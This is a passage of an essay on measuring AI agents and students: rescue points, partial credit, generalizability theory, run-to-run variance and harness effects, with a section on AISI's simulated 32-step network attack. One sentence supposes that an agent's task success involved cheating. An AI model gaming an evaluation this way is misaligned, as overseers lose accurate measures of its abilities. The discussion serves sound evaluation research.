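A model without γ would give three different ability estimates. However, the testlet model can separate γ from θ only if students also answer questions outside the scenario, because a strong student and an average student with a pet lizard could do equally well on the iguana questions.

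The testlet model works when steps share an influence, but not when failing one step blocks the next. If a student can't install a part before choosing one, no value of γ describes the situation well. For such cases, Levy describes models with a direct link from one observable to the next, so that the chance of success at step 2 depends on both skill and the result of step 1.

| Result of step 1 | Skilled student succeeds at step 2 | Unskilled student succeeds at step 2 |
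|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | 40% |
| Failure | 0% | 0% |

A student who fails step 1 is certain to fail step 2, whatever their skill, so the second failure adds no evidence about skill. If the student passes step 1, the result of step 2 counts as evidence in the usual way.

Linked answers can also show more together than separately. Levy discusses two physics questions about head-on collisions. In the first, a car and a small truck of equal weight collide while traveling at the same speed. In the second, the truck weighs twice as much and travels half as fast. The forces on the two vehicles are equal in both collisions. A student who gets the first question right and then says that the heavier truck exerts more force probably believes that heavier objects push harder. The same wrong answer is harder to interpret if the student also missed the first question. Dropping one question from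 each linked pair would therefore lose useful evidence.

### A chain of 32 steps

Long tasks for AI agents have the same structure as the iguana cage but many more steps. Suppose a task has 32 steps, each must succeed before the next can start, and the agent has an independent 95% chance of completing each one. Its chance of finishing the task is 0.95³², or about 19%.

Now suppose the evaluator adds three rescue points, after steps 8, 16 and 24. The task becomes four legs of eight steps, and the agent completes each leg 66% of the time. The rescue points let the evaluator observe every leg in every attempt, without making the agent any better.

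| Leg | Steps | Chance of reaching it without rescue | Chance of reaching it with rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 9–16 | 66% | 100% |
| 3 | 17–24 | 44% | 100% |
| 4 | 25–32 | 29% | 100% |

In ten attempts, the evaluator would see the last leg about three times without rescue and ten times with it. Rescue would take modest extra resources.

Rescue points can also change which agent looks better. In this invented comparison, agent A is equally good throughout, while agent B is weak at the start and excellent afterwards.

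| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per step, steps 1–8 | 95% | 80% |
| Success per step, steps 9–32 | 95% | 99% |
| Finishes all 32 steps unaided | 19% | 13% |
| Average steps completed unaided | 15.3 | 6.9 |
| Average share of legs completed with rescue | 66% | 73% |

Someone who wants an agent to work alone should choose A. A developer deciding what to improve learns more from the rescued runs, which show that B has trouble only in the first eight steps.

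### Step counts on the UK's simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines on which an agent tries to carry out a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The simulation has no active defenders, so success does not show that an agent could successfully attack a well-defended company.

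In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts stopped after about 18 on average. If the model had been equally likely to fail at every step, a 30% completion rate would imply that failed attempts stopped after about 12 on average. The later steps may therefore have been harder than the earlier ones, or some attempts may have run out of budget late in the task. Ten attempts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

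A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more finished attempts in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time.

Counting steps was more useful for weaker models, because every model tested before Mythos Preview would have scored zero on a pass/fail test. Using step counts, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro got less far than the older Sonnet 4.5. AISI averaged ten runs for each model, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per run.

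But steps differ in how much skill they require. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with the stronger Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that it's impossible to tell from such a record whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain planning and action over a long task.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by saving the network's state just before the step where runs stall and starting fresh agents there, each with a summary of what it would have learned by that point. If the fresh agents usually get through, something about the long run probably caused the stalls. If they also fail, the model probably lacks the skill. Starting other fresh agents just after the obstacle would show what the model can do in the later steps, which no earlier run reached.

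These rescued runs help in judging danger as well as in diagnosis. A full unaided run tests whether a model could carry out an attack by itself, but a person with some expertise might get it past a single obstacle. With that help, a model that stalls at step 11 but could do the next 20 would be more dangerous than its step count suggests.

### Partial credit in other agent benchmarks

Several 2026 benchmarks now give partial credit for long tasks. *ClawForge* (2026), which tests agents that work through typed commands, reports two scores from the same checks. One is the share of tasks in which every check passes. The other is a weighted average,

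score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_ns_n) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n),

where s is the result of each check, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. The second score distinguishes an agent that nearly finished from one that broke down at the start.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer-using agents, has about 27 checkpoints per task. Its scorer examines the final state of the computer and ignores the order of the agent's actions, so it does not penalize an unusual route. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of web agents, each check can have prerequisites, and if a prerequisite fails, the checks that depend on it count as failed too.

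Suppose an agent must find a customer's order, change its address, add a gift note, upgrade the shipping and email the customer. It finds the wrong order but does the other four jobs perfectly on it. If those four jobs count only when the first is done correctly, the agent gets 0 out of 5. Scoring each job separately might give it 4 out of 5. The first score better reflects what the customer got, and the second how well the agent edits orders.

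An agent that never finds any order also gets 0 out of 5, although nobody has seen whether it can edit one. As with the second iguana student, the score doesn't show whether the steps went wrong or never happened. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) partly addresses this by letting the judge abstain when the saved trajectory doesn't contain enough evidence about an item. An evaluator could likewise report blocked steps as unobserved.

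Evaluators also have to choose how to average partial credit. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests whether web agents can organize what they find, defines one strict measure and three looser ones. Suppose a task has three checkpoints, with 2, 2 and 6 steps. Agent C gets 2, 2 and 0 steps right, and agent D gets 1, 1 and 5.

| Measure | How it counts | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
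| Success rate | Every step in the task must be right | 0 | 0 |
| Successful checkpoints | Share of checkpoints with every step right | 0.67 | 0 |
| Checkpoint fraction | Average share of steps right within each checkpoint | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Step fraction | Share of all steps right | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Agent C scores higher on two measures and agent D on one. If a checkpoint is useful only when complete, C has done more, because it finished two and D finished none.

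Unlike partial credit, which changes how a failed attempt is scored, a rescue point changes what happens next. Of the benchmarks covered here, *UniClawBench* (2026) comes closest to offering one. Its judge can mark an attempt as passed, failed beyond recovery, or worth continuing, and is instructed to choose another turn from the user over a failing mark when that could help. This gives the agent a second chance but doesn't replace its wrong work with a correct version, so a bad early decision can still affect everything after it.

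### How rankings change

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and argue that pass/fail scoring is a major reason why the best agents become hard to tell apart. On ALE-Bench, whose tasks produce a contest score, the top ten agents differed on that score. They tied when scored only on whether they matched the median human, although nearly half of the runs beat that human. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the gaps between neighboring agents in the top ten were smaller than the errors in the benchmark's own tests.

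The proposed remedy is graded credit, which here measures how good the finished result is, not how many steps the agent completed. It would not help with a task whose result is either right or wrong, such as sending a bank transfer to the correct account.

*Bank-World* (2026) reports an actual change of leader. Each model attempted 25 multi-turn banking tasks eight times each. Anthropic's Opus had the highest rate of full passes, whether Opus or OpenAI's Sol graded the work. With partial credit, Opus led when Sol was the judge, but Google's Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566 when Opus was the judge. That gap equals about an eighth of the credit for a single task, so it is a poor reason to prefer either model. The change of leader also depended on the judge as much as on the scoring rule.

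*Bank-World* calculated its margins of error by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's eight attempts together. This correctly accounts for local dependence, since eight attempts at one mortgage application are much weaker evidence of general banking skill than attempts at eight different jobs. Treating all 200 attempts as independent would probably have made the margins too narrow.

On this evidence, partial credit is most useful for separating agents that would otherwise tie because none of them finishes or all of them pass. It has not yet produced a large, reliable reversal in the ranking of leading models, though the example of the invented agents A and B shows how it could.

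### What rescue points hide

A rescue point removes the chance to see an examinee recover from its own errors. Suppose an agent changes the wrong setting at step 5, and would notice the consequences at step 11 and go back to fix it. If the evaluator corrects the setting at a rescue point after step 8, they will record a failure on steps 1 to 8 and never learn that the agent would have fixed the mistake itself.

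Rescued agents also start each leg from a clean state, whereas in an unaided run they must work with their own half-finished files and wrong assumptions. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to order the tasks or resolve errors they caused themselves. Irregular, an AI security company, has an interest in this conclusion because it was presenting its own benchmark of complete scenarios, but the mechanism is plausible.

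Running the same task with and without rescues would measure how earlier errors affect later steps. If an agent completes each of four rescued legs 66% of the time, and errors don't carry over, it should finish the unaided task about 19% of the time. An unaided rate of 5% would suggest that earlier mistakes, or the length of the run, make later steps harder. A rate of 35% would suggest that the agent often fixes earlier mistakes in later legs. The evaluator would need far more than ten attempts to distinguish these effects from chance, since an agent with a true rate of 19% would fail all ten about 12% of the time.

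## Science performance tasks and the number of tasks a score needs

Rescue points let a tester observe every part of a long task, but the score still describes only that task. American educators ran into this problem around 1990, when several states were trying out hands-on tests. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) found that a student who did well on one task often did badly on the next. This was a bigger problem than disagreement between raters, which many people had worried about, because trained raters agreed closely.

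### Paper towels, black boxes and sow bugs

In their science study, 186 fifth and sixth graders did three investigations. In Paper Towels, students found out which of three towels soaked up the most water and which soaked up the least. In Electric Mysteries, they connected batteries, bulbs and wires to six black boxes to work out what each contained. In Bugs, they tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places and whether they prefer light or dark ones. Students got credit for their procedures as well as their conclusions.

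The researchers ran the same analysis on written math problems, on a California science test with five 15-minute stations, and on two military studies. In the Navy study, retired petty officers watched sailors do jobs in a ship's engine room. In the Marine Corps study, riflemen did 35 tasks, such as giving CPR and measuring distances on a map.

The analysis divides the variation in scores among sources such as differences between people, raters and tasks. The person-by-task interaction was the largest source of error in all five data sets.

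| Data set | People | Variation due to person-by-task interaction | Reliability of a score from one task | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science investigations | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Math problems | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science stations | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy engine-room jobs | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps rifleman jobs | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

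A reliability of 0.15 means that students' scores on two different tasks would correlate at about 0.15. The variation due to raters was zero or negligible throughout, so one well-trained rater may be enough.

Eight California tasks take two hours at 15 minutes each. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that 2.5 hours of testing is needed, which is enough time for ten tasks, about the number required to measure a student's level as well as her rank. Ranking schools takes fewer tasks per student, because each school's score is an average over many students. With 100 students from each school, five tasks would be enough for a reliability of 0.80.

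Supporters of the new tests objected that the researchers had defined science too broadly, or that their tasks were not similar enough. But students' results were also inconsistent across the six black boxes, where students had to answer the same question about different contents. Making tasks more alike might also make them less representative of the subject. Results may have been more consistent across the California stations because students there were told which steps to take, though the researchers note that the two groups of students may also have differed.

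### One formula for tasks and runs

The method behind this analysis is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. For AI agents that all attempt the same tasks several times, we can write its main formula as

G = V_agent / (V_agent + V_interaction / T + V_run / (T × R)),

where T is the number of tasks and R is the number of runs of each task. V_agent is the variance between agents in their average ability across all tasks of the kind. V_interaction measures how much the agents' relative strengths change from task to task. V_run measures how much an agent's result changes when it repeats the same task. G is the generalizability coefficient, the same measure of reliability as in the table above, and it runs from 0 to 1.

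Suppose the three variances are 1, 4 and 1.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total attempts | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 5 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.89 |

Repeating the same five tasks cannot raise G above 0.56, because extra runs shrink only the last term and the interaction term stays at 4/5. One attempt at each of ten tasks gives a higher G than two attempts at each of five. Evaluators often choose extra runs anyway, because a new run takes only computing time, while someone has to write and check a new task.

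The formula leaves out task difficulty because a hard task lowers every agent's score without changing the ranking. If the claim is that an agent can do 60% of such tasks, we also have to account for the difficulty of the chosen tasks by adding V_task / T to the denominator.

### The same student on another day

If each student does each task only once, nobody can tell V_interaction from V_run. A student who does badly on Bugs may find that task hard or may have had a bad day. Cronbach and three other measurement specialists raised this problem in 1997. Shavelson, Ruiz-Primo and Wiley (1999), in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, reexamined the earlier data and agreed, concluding that students' uneven results came both from the particular task and from the combination of task and occasion.

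In one part of the 1993 report's science study, 26 students did Paper Towels and Bugs in May and again in October. The person-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, and the interaction of person, task and occasion for 59%. Consistent differences between students accounted for only 4%, partly because nearly all of them did well. Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue (2000) gave eighth graders two tests on electric circuits about a month apart and also found that scores looked less dependable once the analysis took the occasion into account.

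This affects how a tester should spend money. If the variances in the example above were 1, 1 and 4, most of the error would come from runs. With one run of each of five tasks, G would still be 0.50, so data from single runs could not distinguish the two cases. But two runs of each task would raise G to 0.63 instead of 0.53, and unlimited runs would raise it to 0.83 instead of 0.56.

The two sources are hard to separate in children, who may remember in October what they learned in May. An agent can start each run from the same state with no memory of the last one, so an evaluator can measure V_run directly.

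The reanalysis also changed a finding about simulations. In 1993, computer simulations of the science tasks agreed poorly with direct observation of students using real equipment, while students' notebooks agreed well with it. The 1999 paper found all three methods equally interchangeable, and found that students' inconsistency across tasks and occasions limited how far any two of them could agree. So when someone does well in a simulation and badly with the real equipment, the simulation may not be at fault, because the same person's performance might have varied as much between two attempts with the real equipment.

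### Medical cases

Examiners in medicine call the same pattern case specificity. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing one kind of medical exam, explains that solving one problem is a poor predictor of solving another.

*A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview* reports on a possible way of choosing medical students, in which 29 participants discussed three cases with two judges. The interaction between participant and case accounted for 51% of the variation in scores, and the judges for less than 1%. But overall differences between participants accounted for 42%, so three cases were enough for a coefficient of 0.70. Practicing physicians performed less consistently across simulated scenarios, which included a hemorrhage. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* estimates that they would need more than 20 scenarios, with two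 raters for each, to reach 0.70.

In a chapter of Drasgow's *Technology and Testing* (2016), Brian Clauser, Melissa Margolis and Jerome Clauser, who work on medical exams, note that simulations take longer than multiple-choice questions, so fewer fit into the same exam. They add that differences between tasks may be the largest source of error.

Not every exam shows this pattern. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a Korean study, attributed most of the variation to the items within each case and 2% or less to the cases. It recommends adding items to each case, and found that the eight-case exam exceeded 0.70 with an average of more than 21 items per case. A tester has to estimate the variances for a particular exam before deciding whether to add cases or items.

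A task's context can also change scores even when the underlying problem stays the same. In FaulT-Bench, agents' scores on healthy networks depended on the wording of the false complaint. An evaluator who wanted a score that held for all kinds of complaint would treat wording as another source of variation and test each network with several versions of the complaint.

### Repeated runs of the same agent

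Most evaluations of coding agents run each task once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs. They ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of twelve setups, for 60,000 attempts in all. The setups combined three models, two harnesses and two settings for how randomly the model picks its next word. Depending on the setup, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst.

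Scores varied even when the model was set to always choose the most likely next token, because small differences in the servers' arithmetic can change which token that is. In one example, two runs of the same model were identical for the first 93 tokens. In the first run, the model then searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

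Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent to reliably detect a difference of 2 points, and about 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. One of their setups solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but 15.5% in all five.

These calculations treat the 500 tasks as fixed. If the tasks were instead a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, a single run with a 34.4% success rate would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. Variation between runs and the choice of tasks each contribute about 1.5 points, combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. Repeated runs could remove only the variation between runs.

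An agent's average score can also stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one setup of a coding agent five times, and the overall scores had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But of the 32 test points, the agent passed 15 every time, failed 1 every time, and passed the other 16 in only some runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found that a model could get very different scores in three runs of the same long task. It attributes this to early decisions, such as which application to open first, that affect everything the agent does afterwards.

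*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses 52 runs of one coding task for each pairing it tests. This design works well for studying how much an agent's finished work varies, but it would be a poor way to rank agents in general. With the invented variances of 1, 4 and 1, even unlimited runs of one task give a G of only 0.20.

### Three out of five long tasks

Long tasks are especially scarce because they take people days to write and check. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person needs. Its suite had 228 tasks, only 5 of which would take a person 16 hours or more.

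If an agent solves 3 of the 5, the Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate of about 23% to 88%. An agent that usually fails such tasks and one that usually completes them could both easily get this result. If the evaluator decided that one of the three successes involved cheating, the score would drop from 60% to 40%.

Running each task six times does not solve the problem. If the agent succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, the same formula would give an interval of about 42% to 75%, but that interval is valid only if the attempts are 30 independent tests. They cover only five tasks, so the interval for long tasks in general should be wider. In the extreme case, the agent solves three tasks every time and never solves the other two, and the 30 attempts give no more information than the original five.

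### When more tasks stop helping

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalizability theory to 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The runs cover 54 models (counting each reasoning setting separately) and 13 harnesses. They found that reliability depends on what is being ranked. Across the benchmarks, it ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models.

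The gap arises because a model may do well in one harness and badly in another, and this variation counts as error only when the evaluator wants to rank the models alone. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The increase would not exceed 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks.

This seems to contradict the school studies, in which more tasks were the remedy. The difference is in what counts as a new task. Paper Towels and Bugs are quite different investigations, whereas a benchmark may contain hundreds of tasks of one kind, and a model that is unusually good at that kind will do well on all of them. Hardy and colleagues therefore add terms to the formula for the interactions of models with benchmarks and harnesses. Squaring the standard deviations they report gives these approximate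 variances:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between models | 0.61 |
| Model and benchmark | 0.27 |
| Model and harness | 0.13 |
| Model, benchmark and harness together | 0.30 |
| Model and task | 0.77 |
| Remaining variation in a single pass/fail result | 3.29 |

Only the last two shrink as tasks are added to one benchmark. With 100 tasks, they contribute about (0.77 + 3.29) / 100 = 0.04, so adding more tasks would help little. The other three interactions shrink when the evaluator adds benchmarks or harnesses.

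| Design | Approximate G for ranking models |
|---|---|
| One benchmark, 100 tasks, one harness | 0.45 |
| One benchmark, unlimited tasks, one harness | 0.46 |
| One benchmark, unlimited tasks, two harnesses | 0.56 |
| Nine benchmarks, 100 tasks in all, one harness | 0.72 |
| Nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks, one harness | 0.76 |

These values are close to the researchers' own projections, in which spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raises reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but the researchers estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144.

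They also checked the rankings against four benchmarks they had not used. Ranking the models by estimated general ability agreed with the outside results better than ranking them by average score (average rank correlation 0.79 compared with 0.46). Three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the fourth involved 20. The researchers say the advantage is not conclusive on any single benchmark.

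The estimates for harnesses are the weakest part of the analysis. Each benchmark used only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 appeared on a single benchmark, so it is hard to separate a harness's effect from its benchmark's. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two harnesses' rankings of the models was 0.15, with a 95% interval from near zero to 0.58. The recommendation to test models in several harnesses still seems sound, because an evaluator who uses only one cannot estimate the harness's effect.

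### Where the comparison with students weakens

Generalizability theory was designed for testing large numbers of people, but an evaluation of AI agents may include only a handful of models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed five models on four benchmarks, each in four harnesses, and reported a coefficient of 0.25 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval is so wide that the ranking of the models could be worthless or very reliable. Adding benchmarks or harnesses would help, but there are too few leading models to match the sample sizes used in testing people.

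With so few models, the method may also find an effect that isn't there. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), a study of how far a model's apparent preferences depend on the instrument used to measure them, suggests checking for this by running the same calculation on data with no instrument effect. It argues that the result means nothing without that comparison. The researchers also repeated their analysis with each model left out in turn.

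A coefficient also depends on which examinees the tester includes. If they are all about equally good, V_agent is small and reliability is low, however good the test. This happened with the 26 science students, nearly all of whom scored well. Hardy and colleagues say the same about leading models, whose abilities are often close together. Adding a few old, weak models to a leaderboard would raise its coefficient without making it any more useful for choosing between the top two.

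Models are also less independent of one another than children who share a teacher, because one model can be a slightly modified copy of another. Of the three models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview was a version of Qwen3-32B, another of the three, with extra training for coding. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so a task whose solution is online may be easier for all of them. That does not affect the ranking much, but it makes every score too high as a measure of performance on new work. If the solution was in only some models' training data, the effect looks like a person-by-task interaction, although it does not come from the models' strengths.

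The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger set. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessments for Adult Education* (2002) describes a way to arrange this, in which experts agree on what a subject covers, write a large pool of tasks to represent it, and draw a few at random for each test. The report warns that this takes a lot of time and fails if the experts cannot agree on the subject's boundaries.

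Builders of agent benchmarks more often collect existing tasks that software can check. SWE-bench Verified uses problems reported in public code projects, so it leaves out work that nobody wrote down or that has no automatic tests. The Harbor Index, which Hardy and colleagues used to check their results, has 82 tasks left from more than 6,000 candidates after filtering for difficulty and removing flawed ones. We can infer little from a model's score on these 82 about how often it would succeed on an ordinary task.

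The interval of 23% to 88% for the five long tasks rests on the same assumption, so it covers only the uncertainty from having few tasks. If the five are easier to check or more neatly described than most 16-hour jobs, the success rate on real jobs could lie outside the interval.

A company choosing an agent for its own help desk can avoid much of this problem by drawing 100 of last year's tickets at random, removing private details, and running each candidate on all of them. Because the sample represents a known set of tasks, the formula's error bars are valid, provided that next year's tickets resemble last year's.

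## The NAEP simulation study and the influence of the interface on scores

A company that tests agents on its own tickets still has to connect each agent to its help-desk system, and a poor connection can make a capable agent fail. Screens and menus cause the same problem in tests of people. An eighth grader who knows how to run a fair experiment may do badly on a computer-based test of that skill because she can't find the button that draws a graph. In 2003, NAEP ran a study that scored this kind of computer skill separately from science skill.

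### The balloon task

*Measuring Problem Solving with Technology* (Bennett, Persky and colleagues, 2010) describes the study as a demonstration of what NAEP could measure on a computer but not on paper. The testers randomly assigned each student in a nationally representative sample of eighth graders from 222 schools to one of two tasks. In the Search task, 1,077 students searched a simulated web of about 5,000 pages to find out why scientists sometimes explore planets with gas balloons. In the Simulation task, 1,032 students had an hour to experiment with a simulated helium balloon.

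The Simulation students worked on three problems. The first was how the mass a balloon carries affects the height it reaches, which falls linearly as mass increases. One student found that the balloon rose to 36,211 feet with 10 pounds on board and 22,326 feet with 50. Next they varied the helium. Below a critical amount the balloon stays on the ground, and above it the balloon rises to the same height regardless of how much helium is added. The last problem combined mass and helium. Students could run as many experiments as they liked, make tables and graphs, and then write a conclusion.

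NCES's *Problem Solving in Technology-Rich Environments* (2007), the official report from the US government's education statistics agency, explains how software scored this work. For the mass problem, it rated the set of masses that a student had tried:

| Masses tried | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10, 50, 90 | Best |
| 10, 60, 90 | Very good |
| 10, 90 | Good |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | Insufficient |

The last student ran the most experiments but covered less than half of the range, so she has little evidence that the line stays straight.

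### Computer skill as its own scale

The designers defined computer skill narrowly, as the mostly mechanical skills of pointing, clicking, typing and operating the tools. They scored it from nine observables, including how often a student used the tools in the wrong order, how often she opened the computer help and how many characters she typed in her conclusions. Eleven observables measured exploration, meaning the choice of experiments, tables and graphs. Another eight measured synthesis, mostly whether the conclusions were right.

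A log printed in the 2007 report illustrates the distinction between exploration skill and computer skill. A student working on the mass problem launched one balloon, then made a graph of altitude against helium. The student operated the graph tool without trouble but plotted the wrong variable, which is an error of exploration.

| Scale | Observables | Internal consistency | Correlation with a computer knowledge test | Correlation with a science knowledge test |
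|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer skills | 9 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Exploration | 11 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Synthesis | 8 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Total | 28 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

After correction for measurement error, the three smaller scales correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.74. The balloon scales still overlapped a lot, but they were more distinct than the scales of NAEP's regular science test, which correlate at 0.90 to 0.93. In the Search task, computer skill and scientific inquiry correlated at only 0.57.

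The computer scale probably did not measure computer skill alone. It correlated slightly more with science knowledge than with computer knowledge, although each knowledge test had only ten questions and the gap may be due to chance. The length of students' written conclusions correlated most strongly with the scale, at 0.72 to 0.78. This length partly reflects what students learned, since even a fast typist who has discovered nothing about balloons will not write much.

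### What a separate score can and cannot fix

Suppose half of all students understand experiments and, independently, half can use the graph tool. A student who has both abilities makes a useful graph 80% of the time, and anyone else does so 10% of the time. Suppose one student makes no useful graph.

| What the tester knows about her computer skill | Probability that she understands experiments |
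|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 |
| She can work the graph tool | 0.18 |
| She cannot work the graph tool | 0.50 |

If a student can't work the graphing tool, a missing graph gives no evidence about her science skill, so the estimated probability that she has the skill doesn't change. If she can work the tool, the missing graph is strong evidence that she lacks the skill.

NAEP's scoring did not make this correction. It tied each action to one skill, so a missing graph lowered the estimate of exploration whatever the cause. The study's model also linked the skills through overall problem solving. In such a network, evidence of weak computer skill tends to lower the estimate of exploration, whereas in the example the same evidence raises it from 0.38 to 0.50.

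The separate scale for computer skill can still help with comparisons between groups. On scales with a standard deviation of 35, students who qualified for free school lunches scored lower than those who paid full price by 27 points on exploration, 29 on synthesis and 27 on computer skill. The interface may have caused part of the gap in science, or both gaps may come from unequal schooling. If poorer students had scored lower on exploration but not on computer skill, trouble with the interface would have been an unlikely explanation. NCES also warns against generalizing the results to the problem-solving of the nation's eighth graders, because the study used only two scenarios.

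### Practice with games

Games add their own controls and conventions. Some of the middle-school students who tested SimCityEDU were not used to a mouse. Players do almost everything in the game by pointing, so trouble with the mouse could make a student who planned carefully appear careless. In the NAEP study, students who said they played computer games to a moderate or large extent scored higher on exploration than students who never played. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the task resembled complex games, in which players also change conditions and keep track of the outcomes. It is also possible that students who were better at science played more games.

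In *The interplay of game elements with psychometric qualities, learning, and enjoyment*, Kim and Shute (2015) examined the effect of gaming experience in Physics Playground and tested whether changing the game's menu would change what its scores meant. They randomly assigned 102 undergraduates to play the same 28 levels for two and a half hours in one of two versions. In the fixed-order version, players had to solve most levels in a group before moving on to a harder group. In the free-order version, they could play any level at any time.

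The table gives correlations after allowing for a physics test that students took before playing.

| Correlation between | Fixed order | Free order |
|---|---|---|
| Share of levels solved and later physics test | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Silver trophies and later physics test | 0.29 | −0.11 |
| Gold trophies and later physics test | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Gaming experience and gold trophies | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Silver trophies were evidence of physics understanding in only one of the game's two versions, although the levels were identical. The difference between versions was at the edge of statistical significance for silver trophies and could be chance for gold. Scores were only slightly more reliable with the fixed order (0.96 compared with 0.92). Players who could choose their order mostly took the levels in sequence until they reached the hard ones.

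In both versions, gaming experience predicted gold trophies somewhat better than the later physics test did. This comparison understates the link between physics knowledge and trophies, because the calculation had already controlled for scores on the first test. The first test was also fairly noisy, so some of the gamers' apparent advantage may be physics knowledge that the test missed. Even so, a teacher who ranked these students by gold trophies would partly be ranking them by how much they play video games.

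### Remedies for trouble with the controls

Tutorials are the usual remedy for unfamiliar controls. Kim and Shute gave their players an interactive tutorial, a short video and six warm-up levels, which took up to ten minutes in total, but frequent players still had an advantage afterwards. It might be better to let each student practice until she can complete a specific task, such as drawing a pendulum that swings. The number of tries she needed would then also measure her skill with the controls.

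NAEP combined a tutorial with familiar controls. *Problem Solving in Technology-Rich Environments* explains that the designers used toolbars, dialog boxes and other conventions that computer users would recognize, and Bennett and colleagues add that earlier trials helped them simplify the interface. Students could open computer help at any time, but doing so counted as a sign of weak computer skill. A tester who wants students to use the help freely should not score its use.

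Simpler controls can remove part of what the tester wants to measure. When Shute's team built Physics Playground levels with sliders, a student with a good idea could no longer fail because she drew it clumsily. But a slider also shows the student which quantity to change, so those levels don't test whether she would have thought of using a pendulum.

The remaining remedy is to use a covariate, a measured background variable that the statistical analysis takes into account. NAEP's analysis included students' computer knowledge and whether they had taken the test on a laptop that NAEP brought to the school, as about 40% had. This protects group averages from bias but does not subtract the effect of computer experience. A researcher could also subtract that effect, but this might remove real ability if students who use computers a lot also know more science. I would not adjust one student's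 grade this way, because identical work would get different marks depending on the student's computer experience.

All of these remedies assume that skill with the controls is not part of the construct. NAEP's designers included it because they wanted to measure problem solving *with technology*, so typing legitimately counted toward the total score but was a source of error in the exploration score. Similarly, a syntax error in the Packet Tracer exam is a relevant mistake for a future technician, who will have to type the same commands on real equipment, but it is weak evidence of whether she understands how networks fit together. The tester has to ask whether people will use the same controls in the situation that the claim is about.

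### One model, two harnesses

For an AI agent, the harness takes the place of the screen and the mouse. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions described earlier, was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a shorter version.

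The best scores came from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

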